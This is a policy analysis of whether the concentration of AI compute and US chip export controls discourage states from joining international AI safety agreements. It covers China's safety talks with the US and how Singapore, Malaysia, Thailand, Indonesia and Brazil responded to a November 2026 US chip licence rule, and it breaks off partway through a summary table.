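# Whether compute hierarchies undermine buy-in for international AI safety agreements

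## Why states without advanced AI chips might refuse a safety agreement

An international AI safety agreement is a treaty or declaration in which governments promise to limit, test or inspect the most powerful AI systems. Building those systems takes huge numbers of specialized chips, and the United States and China have most of them. The same two countries would probably have the most say in any effective agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty against building AI far beyond human ability, makes them the initial members of its governing council. Every other government would have to decide whether to accept rules for a technology it can't make and may not be able to buy. Many might refuse, or sign the agreement and do nothing to carry it out.

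### Who holds the compute, and why others don't

Compute means computing power, in practice mostly AI chips in data centers. Developers need it to train a model and then to run it for users. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *AI chips*, a running collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. *Silicon Borders*, a Cairo Review essay on the justice of chip controls, reports that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips working in parallel for weeks or months. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

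According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The US share is still growing, and was 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of AI chips by number, but it relies on less powerful ones. An earlier Epoch AI count, of large clusters in May 2025, gave the US about three-quarters and China 15%, while Germany, Japan and France, once strong in supercomputing, had marginal shares. The two counts measure different things, so China's lower figure in the newer one needn't mean a decline.

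States lack compute for two reasons. The first is export controls, which are laws that require a government licence before listed goods can be sent abroad. The US has used them to restrict chip sales to China since 2022, and it has licence rules for other countries too. The second is that compute is expensive. The biggest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on it in 2026, roughly 2% of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank.

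Cheap electricity doesn't make up for that. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin, 2026), models the trade in compute across 85 countries. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of a unit of compute, and its price is similar everywhere, so production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20%. Higher borrowing costs can cancel out a country's advantage. A cost of capital ten percentage points higher adds about 29 cents per chip-hour, roughly four times the spread in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data center capacity and almost no foreign investment to build more.

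Most countries are in a position similar to Kyrgyzstan's. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli 2026) sorts states into three tiers and finds that the barriers at the bottom are mainly material, such as unreliable power and scarce capital. This matters for diplomacy because poor states would get few chips even if the United States dropped all its export controls, so they cannot blame another government as easily as a state under those controls can. The middle tier includes India, several Gulf monarchies, Türkiye and others that have money and ambition but cannot yet make the critical parts. Some of these are threshold states, a term from nuclear diplomacy for states that lack a restricted technology but could acquire it within some years.

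### What counts as buy-in

Governments can support an agreement to different degrees. A government can sign it, which is the only step for a declaration, or also ratify it, which makes it legally binding. It can admit inspectors, follow the rules, and help enforce them against others, for instance by refusing to ship chips to a violator. The later steps usually demand more of a government, so a long list of signatures is weak evidence that the signatories would accept inspections.

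*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an index of 40 countries, only six of which had signed all five of the main international AI safety declarations and initiatives. The count is evidence of thin participation, but it doesn't distinguish governments that refused to sign a text from those that were never invited to, so it provides little evidence for or against resentment over chips.

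### The case that hierarchy puts states off

One obstacle is legitimacy, the belief among those bound by a rule that its makers had the right to make it and made it fairly. *Silicon Borders* gives three reasons why an excluded state might not see chip controls as legitimate. First, trade is supposed to bring fair gains to everyone who takes part, and controls further disadvantage countries that were already behind. Second, controls are coercive because one government alone decides what others may have, and coercion needs a justification that its targets could accept. Third, if compute is becoming an essential input to a shared world economy, like energy, then its distribution is a matter of justice as well as commerce.

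These are arguments against export controls, but they also apply to safety agreements that depend on those controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes such an agreement, modeled on the nuclear regime, in which a state without a certified system for regulating advanced AI could not import advanced chips. A state that thinks the chip rules are unjust has little reason to think better of a treaty that depends on them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) also raises the concern that summits which rely on a small network of government safety institutes could leave China and other outsiders feeling excluded and less willing to take part.

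Excluded states may also suspect that safety is a pretext. For *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) interviewed officials, companies and analysts in the US, the Gulf and India about American chip policy. One camp in Washington wanted to trade chips for safety and security commitments, such as incident reporting and chip registries. Others would trade them for UN votes, military basing rights or distance from the Chinese company Huawei. People in Riyadh or Bangalore would struggle to tell which kind of bargain the US was offering. There is a real security case for the controls, which *Silicon Borders* also sets out, because a country with a comfortable lead has time to develop AI carefully. But outsiders can't observe motives, and suspicion, correct or not, makes them less willing to join an agreement.

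The last objection is that a cap on AI development would keep states roughly in their current positions, which favors those already ahead. Ereli complains that the summits and declarations so far have dealt with safety risks and regulatory standards but barely addressed who can produce AI. For a government with AI plans of its own, this is probably the most serious of the three objections, because neither more courteous diplomacy nor broader participation would remove it.

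### The case that they would join anyway

Most states without advanced AI chips have no advanced AI training to restrict. Belfield estimates that international rules for the most advanced AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He puts the electricity needed for a top training run in 2030 at 5 gigawatts, about what a city of a million people uses. A government without such a company or power supply gives up very little by promising not to train the most advanced AI.

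If a runaway AI system or an AI-designed pathogen would hurt everyone, states without advanced chips have a reason to want the agreement to work, but less reason to join it. A small country gets nearly all of the protection whether it joins or not, so long as the big developers keep the rules.

Dependence on a supplier is a stronger motive. G42, the leading technology company of the United Arab Emirates, reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, and the US government then approved its partnership with Microsoft. Pressure can also push states toward China. Saudi Arabia, under restrictions on its purchases of US chips, invested $400 million in the Chinese AI startup Zhipu. Winter-Levy reports that opponents of tight controls fear the tentative cooperation of India and the UAE on AI safety "could quickly evaporate" if the US cut off their access. How far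 dependence produces agreement probably depends on whether a second supplier exists, and for now there barely is one. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, the main US chip designer.

It is also possible that states with advanced chips are more likely to refuse than states without them. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) observe that many foreign governments, including some with no AI industry, are asking to be included. They recommend that the US refuse binding limits, which they think its rivals would exploit to catch up. Asking to be included is not the same as accepting inspectors, but it suggests that many excluded states object more to being left out than to the idea of rules.

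### A simple condition for joining

A toy inequality helps to keep these considerations apart. It is an illustration, and the units are invented. A state joins if

*s* + *p* + *r* > *c* + *f*

- *s* is the value of benefits reserved for members, such as chips or funding.
- *p* is the value of the penalties it avoids by joining.
- *r* is the reduction in risk that its own joining causes.
- *c* is the cost of the obligations, including the options it gives up.
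- *f* is the political cost of endorsing a rule that its public or its leaders think unfair.

The definition of *r* excludes protection that a state would have anyway, because such protection can't be a reason to join. Suppose two hypothetical states are offered the same benefits and would face the same penalties.

| | *s* | *p* | *r* | *c* | *f* | For joining | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
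| Poor state with no AI prospects | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | joins |
| Threshold state | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 11 | refuses |

The poor state joins even though it finds the rule unfair and its membership makes nobody safer. Without the penalties, it would stay out, because its reasons to join would total 2 and its reasons to stay out would total 3. A government that signs mainly to avoid punishment seems unlikely to do much to enforce the agreement later.

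The threshold state's decision depends almost entirely on *c*, what it would have to give up. Even if the drafters fixed every complaint about fairness, so that *f* fell to zero, the state would still gain 6 units and give up 8. To bring it in, they would also have to add more than 2 units of benefits or ask it to give up less.

If real states behave anything like this, most refusals should come from threshold states, and most of the poorest states should sign. This prediction can be checked against the history of earlier treaties. Evidence against it would include threshold states that joined early in return for few concessions, and poor states that stayed out on principle.

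### The treaty-entry game

Aarne and Petrie (2025) analyze entry more formally, though for a different pair of players. Their paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, covers AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to outsiders how their owner has used them. In an appendix, they examine whether two rival powers would enter an agreement that relied on such chips, and whether they would keep it.

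Each side either cooperates or races. If both cooperate, the present balance of power holds and each gets a payoff of 1. If they race, one side eventually wins and gets *U(W)*, the value of dominance relative to that peaceful outcome. The loser gets 0. With probability *P(doom)* the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or loss of control over the AI, and then both get 0. Write *P(W|D)* for a state's chance of winning if it is the one that defects. Cooperation is the better choice when

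*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)* < 1

Aarne and Petrie's example values are 1.5 for winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Cooperation then holds as long as the defector's chance of winning is below about 74%. At the point of entry the two sides start unequal, because one is ahead in AI and therefore likelier to win. With these values a leader who has an 80% chance should stay out, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08. Raise the risk of catastrophe to 20% and the product falls to 0.96, so the same leader should join. Above a one-in-three risk, even certain victory would not be worth the race. (They print the cut-off for that last result as 1/*U(W)*; their own inequality gives 1 − 1/*U(W)*.)

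The laggard, by contrast, has an expected payoff from the race of 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 at the 10% risk, against 1 from the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to a reluctant leader. In this example the leader needs only a little over 0.08 extra, and the laggard could give up far more than that and still come out ahead. It might accept a lower ceiling on its own chips, more intrusive inspections than the leader faces, or fewer votes on changes to the rules. Each of these concessions would favor the state with more compute and make the agreement look less fair in the laggard's own country.

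No one knows how likely the leader is to win. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the US about seven months ahead of China and says states' incentives when they enter an agreement may be very sensitive to that gap.

The weaker side in the game is eager to join, but the threshold state in the inequality above refuses. The results differ because refusal has different consequences. In the game, refusal leads to a race that the weaker side will probably lose. A third state such as India or Saudi Arabia can refuse while the two leading powers continue to restrain each other, so it keeps its options open and still gets most of the safety. It would have much more reason to join if it believed that its refusal would make the agreement collapse. The game also treats losing to a rival as no better than nuclear war, which Aarne and Petrie concede is unrealistic. If states see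 defeat as less bad than that, racing becomes more tempting.

### When a refusal matters

A holdout (a state that stays outside an agreement most others have joined) is a practical problem only if it could build, host or pass on advanced compute. Very few states could build it. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the world's top 60 AI data centers are in China. Huawei's big site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest one, in Tennessee. If China is that far behind with its own chip industry, a holdout starting from nothing would need many years to build advanced compute.

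Hosting data centers is easier. Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers, and Epoch AI points out that US export rules generally let Chinese customers rent computing power in data centers outside China. Hosting a data center does not by itself give a government control over what happens there, a point that *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) makes about the whole AI supply chain. But a host government can keep inspectors off its territory and, in the extreme case that worries some American analysts, could seize the site.

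A country can pass chips on to others without having any AI ambitions of its own. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling, though mismatched customs records don't prove it. Epoch AI estimates that, across all routes, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia chip) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. That figure is the median of an estimate ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A transit country therefore fits neither row of the table above. It has no AI program to give up, but it would lose trade if it enforced the rules honestly, and its cooperation would matter to everyone else.

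All of this assumes that dangerous AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield acknowledges that his scheme depends on this, and Aarne and Petrie warn that better algorithms could eventually make even computations below a treaty's threshold dangerous. In that case, a state's refusal to join could be a concern even if it had only a modest stock of older chips.

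## China's part in AI safety talks while under chip controls

China is the main target of US chip controls, so it is the hardest test of whether excluded states will cooperate on AI safety. It stayed in safety talks as the controls tightened, which counts against the view that denying states chips makes them refuse to cooperate. But China has promised very little so far, and it may have had reasons to talk that few other excluded states share.

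### Four years of controls, three years of talks

| Date | US chip controls | China and AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First licence rules for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | |
| October 2023 | Tighter: rules extend to slower chips designed for China | Publishes its Global AI Governance Initiative |
| November 2023 | | Signs the Bletchley Declaration; agrees to AI talks with the US |
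| May 2024 | | First official AI talks with the US, in Geneva |
| November 2024 | | Agrees with the US on human control of nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | Tighter: high-bandwidth memory, more blacklisted firms | |
| January 2025 | Tighter: AI Diffusion Rule, covering most of the world | |
| February 2025 | | Signs the Paris summit declaration, which the US rejects |
| April 2025 | Tighter: Nvidia's H20 chip needs a licence | |
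| May 2025 | Looser: US scraps the Diffusion Rule | |
| July 2025 | Looser: H20 sales can resume | |
| November 2025 | Looser: US suspends a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | |
| December 2025 | Looser: Trump says he will allow sales of the better H200 | |
| May 2026 | No new controls at the Beijing summit | Announces a new AI dialogue with the US |
| September 2026 | | Agrees to a channel for AI incidents |
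| 16 November 2026 | Tighter: new limits, including on chips in data centers abroad | |
| 19 November 2026 | | Xi and Trump discuss AI in Shenzhen |

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by designing slower chips for Chinese buyers, and a year later the US Commerce Department rewrote its technical limits to cover those chips too. In 2024 the department added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. The Diffusion Rule mattered more to other countries than to China, which already faced the strictest treatment.

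Under President Donald Trump, the US has both loosened and tightened its chip controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), published in April, calls the policy inconsistent and mercurial. Trump relaxed the limits on the H200 and attached a 25% tariff, while Congress worked on a bill to make companies verify that their chips stay in authorized places. The US then tightened the controls in November. Even after that, the H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

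### What the two governments agreed

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the dangers of the most capable AI systems, in November 2023, about two weeks after the US tightened its chip controls. Later that month, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in California and announced a channel for consulting on AI. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without a few concrete topics, the talks could become a forum for "ritual airing of grievances."

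The only round of those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's State Council called the exchange in-depth and constructive and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Chinese officials also protested against US technology restrictions at the meeting, SecurityWeek reported. The meeting produced no joint statement or common project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The delegations may have come for different purposes. White House and State Department officials led the American side and wanted a technical discussion of risk, while Geopolitechs interpreted China's choice of delegates as a sign that Beijing cared most about relations with Washington.

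Six months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings (2025) traces this commitment to years of unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts. It is the most specific commitment in the sequence, though neither side can check whether the other keeps it.

The two governments did not revive official AI talks until the Beijing summit of May 2026. They announced the terms in September, after Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which nearly match. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the State Council called it an AI dialogue. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed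 up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which found no major breakthroughs.

Bessent added on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

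The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November is harder to characterize because the two governments described it differently. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they hadn't gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. The next day Bessent announced an agreement on military AI and gave two versions of it. In one, humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes. In the other, no *major* military operation should begin without a human. The first version would cover individual targeting systems and automated missile defenses, most of which the second would leave out.

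*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the account published by Xinhua, China's official news agency. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and to keep it always under human control. The account does not mention guardrails, military decisions or chips, so the military agreement rests on American statements for now. Beijing may well accept the agreement, since it is close to the Lima principle and to Xi's own words, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how it would work.

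### What China has not accepted

None of these announcements commits China to admit inspectors, limit the size of a training run or let outsiders test its models. The dialogue covers testing practices and serious incidents "without a commitment to slow AI development," according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). China has signed declarations and agreed to talk, which are the least demanding forms of buy-in.

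Like China, the United States has not accepted binding limits. In September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China can hardly have refused a binding deal that Washington didn't want, so it would be a mistake to blame the lack of one on resentment over chips.

### Chips as a grievance and as a condition

Chinese policy documents treat the chip controls as a matter of AI governance. China published its Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, one day after the US tightened its controls. The initiative calls for risk-based testing and human control of AI, and opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists foreign technology barriers and export restrictions among the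 risks of AI itself, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. On that view, any safety talks should cover chip controls.

There is little sign that Beijing has made easing chip controls a condition for taking part in AI safety talks. It complained about the controls in Geneva but still attended. In September 2026 it agreed to the incident channel even though the two sides had postponed the question of technology restrictions to a later round, as *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which announced the channel, includes no condition about chips.

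This restraint is informative because Beijing has broken off other talks in protest. It suspended climate and military talks with the US in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over arms sales to the island. It has not publicly suspended AI talks over chips. Those talks did lapse after Geneva, and Beijing may have quietly refused to continue them, but *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the stall to a mismatch between political and technical delegates.

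### Does engagement fall when controls tighten?

US chip controls do not undermine China's participation in AI safety talks in any simple way. China attended the Bletchley summit two weeks after one tightening of the controls and received Trump in Shenzhen three days after another. The long gap in official talks, from May 2024 to May 2026, only partly fits the theory that controls discourage participation. The US added memory chips and the Diffusion Rule to its controls in the first half of that gap, but the talks still didn't resume while Washington was loosening them in the second half.

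The timing is weak evidence, though. Diplomats schedule summits months ahead, so Shenzhen shows only that Xi was unwilling to cancel a meeting over chips, not that chips don't matter to him. The talks may also influence the controls. According to the Heritage Foundation (2026), the US announced no new export controls at the May summit, where both governments prioritized preserving their economic truce. When relations are good, there may be both fewer controls and more talks, without either causing the other.

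The record counts against the strong claim that a state under chip controls will refuse to discuss safety at all, but it has little bearing on whether such a state would admit inspectors. In the earlier inequality, *c* is close to zero for talks because a state gives up very little by joining them, so China could think the chip rules deeply unfair and still find talks worthwhile. Inspections would raise *c* a great deal, and no government has yet asked Beijing to accept them in a real negotiation.

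### Other reasons to talk

China is near the frontier of AI, so an agreement to limit the most advanced systems would achieve little without it. China can therefore expect to help write the rules, which gives it a reason to attend that Kenya and even India lack. This makes its participation under chip controls a poor guide to how those countries will behave.

China may also take part because it fears the same dangers as the United States. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found shared concerns, such as unreliable systems. An article from Tsinghua University proposes starting with misuse by non-state actors, especially in cyberattacks and biology. Another Chinese expert, quoted in the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, thinks a sweeping framework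 is unrealistic and recommends narrow areas where both countries clearly face the risk. The unofficial talks run by Brookings and Tsinghua give this explanation some support. They continued through periods of high tension, and Brookings (2026) attributes this to mutual interest rather than trust.

The third explanation is trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that negotiators discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues just before the Washington summit, and the US Treasury Secretary speaks for the American side on both subjects. Beijing has good reason to keep the whole relationship calm while tariffs are under negotiation, and an AI dialogue is an easy way to help do that.

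Trade probably explains much of the timing, since official AI talks revived while the truce held. Shared dangers explain the choice of topics much better than trade does. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it lapses but the incident channel survives, fear of common risks will look like the stronger motive.

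### Could the US trade chips for a safety deal?

One way to use the controls as leverage is to keep China behind, so that it needs an agreement more. Bessent came close to this position in May 2026, when he doubted that there would be any AI talks if China were leading in AI. He expected to put American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world," The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators held nearly the opposite view, that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

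Alternatively, Washington could license better chips to China in return for inspections or limits on training, much as some American officials hoped to do with the Gulf states. Licences suit this purpose because the US can grant them in small batches and stop if China breaks the agreement, though it can't recall chips it has already shipped.

Chatham House doubts the controls are worth as much as either plan assumes. Smugglers get around them. Developers can make up for weaker hardware with better algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it released a competitive model far more cheaply than its US rivals. Countries also compete over how widely they use AI, for which smaller models often suffice. The comment is about slowing China down, not about a safety deal, but the argument also applies to one, since a state that can manage without American chips won't give up much to get them.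 Chatham House acknowledges that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies.

The evidence on Chinese demand for American chips is mixed. Bessent reported few orders for the H200 and thought China was building its own chip industry instead. Yet smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands of American chips, so some buyers in China want them badly. Perhaps companies want the chips but the government wants independence, in which case an offer of more H200s would appeal least to the government, which would have to sign the agreement. The government would also have to trust the offer, which may be hard because the US banned the H20 and then allowed it again within about three months.

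Another weakness of pressure is that controls strong enough to bring China into talks could lead the US to leave them. In the entry game from the previous section, suppose tighter controls raise the American chance of winning an AI race from 70% to 80%, with victory worth 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe. China's expected payoff from racing falls from about 0.41 to 0.27, so it wants an agreement more. But the American payoff from racing rises from about 0.95 to 1.08, which is more than the 1 an agreement is worth, so the US would now rather race.

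MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. They favor a modest exchange of technical practices on risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, without a negotiated bargain like those in arms control. This would protect the talks from the chip dispute, but negotiators could not offer to ease the controls, the one concession China might accept in return for inspections.

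Washington has so far used its leverage over chips to seek concessions other than AI safety commitments. It suspended the rule on subsidiaries in November 2025 as part of a wider deal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists China's promises in that deal, which covered rare earths, fentanyl ingredients and its retaliation against US chip companies. In return for allowing H200 sales to China, Washington asked for a 25% payment.

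## How five countries answered the US chip rule of November 2026

The United States restricts chip sales to China because it sees China as a rival. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are trading partners, and their companies could generally buy advanced American AI chips without a licence until 19 November 2026, when the US began to require one. These countries are a useful comparison with China because they have no advanced AI of their own and can't expect to be asked to write the rules. In the first two and a half weeks after the change, their governments mostly asked for clarification, and several promised to police their own data centers.

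### What needs a licence

The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department. It is an interim final rule, so it applies at once, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing controls by renting computing power in third countries. The announcement also credited the text to the National Security Council and the Treasury.

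One part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any of the five countries or to transfer them between owners inside one, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS requires the licence because someone might divert the chips to China. If the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States, the seller doesn't need a licence but must report the sale. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one.

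Another part depends on who will use the chips, and it applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Significant means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

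989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

So the limit is about 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer, faster chips. Chinese companies can still rent enough American chips abroad for modest projects, but far fewer than the tens of thousands at one site that a leading model needs.

The rule adds up the compute in data centers that work as one system, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting chips between them. For example, an operator might rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two such sites. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they provide 15.8 million, so the operator's suppliers need a licence. Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions."

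### The tiered rule it replaced

The Biden administration had tried a much broader rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published that January and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Everyone else, including all five countries in this section, was in the middle tier, which capped how much compute each country could import. The rule also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. After industry and US partners protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It didn't formally rescind the rule, though, so for eighteen months companies were unsure which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule deleted most of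 it, as Morrison Foerster explain.

The two schemes probably feel different to the governments under them. The 2025 scheme grouped the five with well over a hundred other countries, and partners complained loudly. In 2026, BIS named the five as places from which chips leak to China. That is more embarrassing, but it also lets a government try to improve its position by showing that the chips stay where they are supposed to.

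### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's digital and trade ministries answered within a day. In a joint statement reported in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), they told companies that the government was already talking to US authorities about the rule's scope and about "trusted access" for Singaporean firms. They added that they do not condone companies using Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, had spoken to the US deputy secretary of state.

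Despite the courtesy, there was some friction between Singapore and the United States. Investigators in both countries are looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia customer suspected of giving Chinese firms access to restricted chips. Megaspeed denies this. The week before the rule came out, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that it had received only limited American help with its investigation. Stan also relays a report that the US Commerce Secretary had put off listing Singapore several times, until his department was criticized over smuggling. If the report is right, politics in Washington influenced the timing as much as anything Singapore did.

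Malaysia has more to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts investment in data centers and cloud computing at 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. Some of those projects rely on Chinese customers. Even so, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Reuters on 18 November that data center operators should comply with the American rules. He also promised to inform all 117 approved data center projects of the requirements, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

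Malaysia asked the US Embassy and trade representatives for details of the licensing terms and of how the rule treats data centers that serve third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Johari said that nobody had yet given Malaysia evidence of tenants re-exporting chips and that "we cannot simply accuse."

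*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that by 24 November the government was preparing an advisory to warn data centers about companies on the US blacklist. On 12 November, Johari said Malaysia was also considering a law that would let the government monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (AsiaOne, 2026) connects the idea to renewed scrutiny of smuggling through the country. BIS released its rule four days after Johari spoke, so the rule can't have caused the proposal, though the expectation of one might have.

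### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thai officials played the rule down. The Board of Investment expected no effect because the country's main digital investors are American, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reports a similar view from the central bank. The Finance Ministry conceded that chips might take longer to arrive. It told people not to panic and thought the rule would help bring order to Thailand's data center industry, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026).

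The Commerce Ministry was a little more worried. It stressed that the rule was a licence requirement, not a ban, and that only 0.7% of Thailand's chip imports come from the United States, but it still wanted urgent talks about the criteria and exemptions, Bangkokbiznews reported. The 0.7% figure understates Thailand's exposure, because most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and the rule covers chips that American companies design even when someone else makes them abroad. The Board of Investment's argument is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if American companies escape the licence requirement, the burden falls on everyone else. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that US cloud firms could gain an advantage over other operators in the country.

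Indonesia took longer to settle on a response and was still reviewing the possible effects on 19 November, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). Eight days later the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, announced three measures: a unified position across ministries, firmer action against misuse of data centers, and talks with the US on licensing. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) quotes her urging operators to find out who their customers are and what they use the computing power for. She described the relationship with Washington as strategic and constructive.

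By then Nvidia had reportedly stopped its manufacturing partners from shipping any AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. This was a bigger problem for Indonesia than licensing. The rule allows sales case by case, but the four governments can't end Nvidia's halt just by satisfying BIS. Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reports that on 1 December Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said he looked forward to working with Singapore, Indonesia and others on secure exports, but that only "trusted partners" would keep their access to American technology.

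Brazil is the hardest of the five to classify because its government was still forming a position. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported on 17 November that the government was assessing the rule's impact. Brazilian journalists were more critical. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, noted that BIS identified no Brazilian company involved in diversion and gave no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil. He also objected to the advantage for American investors and pointed out that a public supercomputer project worth about 1 billion reais, meant to make Brazil less dependent on foreign computing, might now need Washington's permission. A week later Galão (2026), in *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump*, counted the chip rule among the causes of a renewed quarrel between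 President Lula and Trump, but this is a newspaper's description, not a diplomatic protest.

### Sorting the responses

| | Complying | Negotiating | Protesting | Turning to other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Promises action against firms that break its laws | Talks with the US on "trusted access" | Only over US help with the Megaspeed case | None reported |
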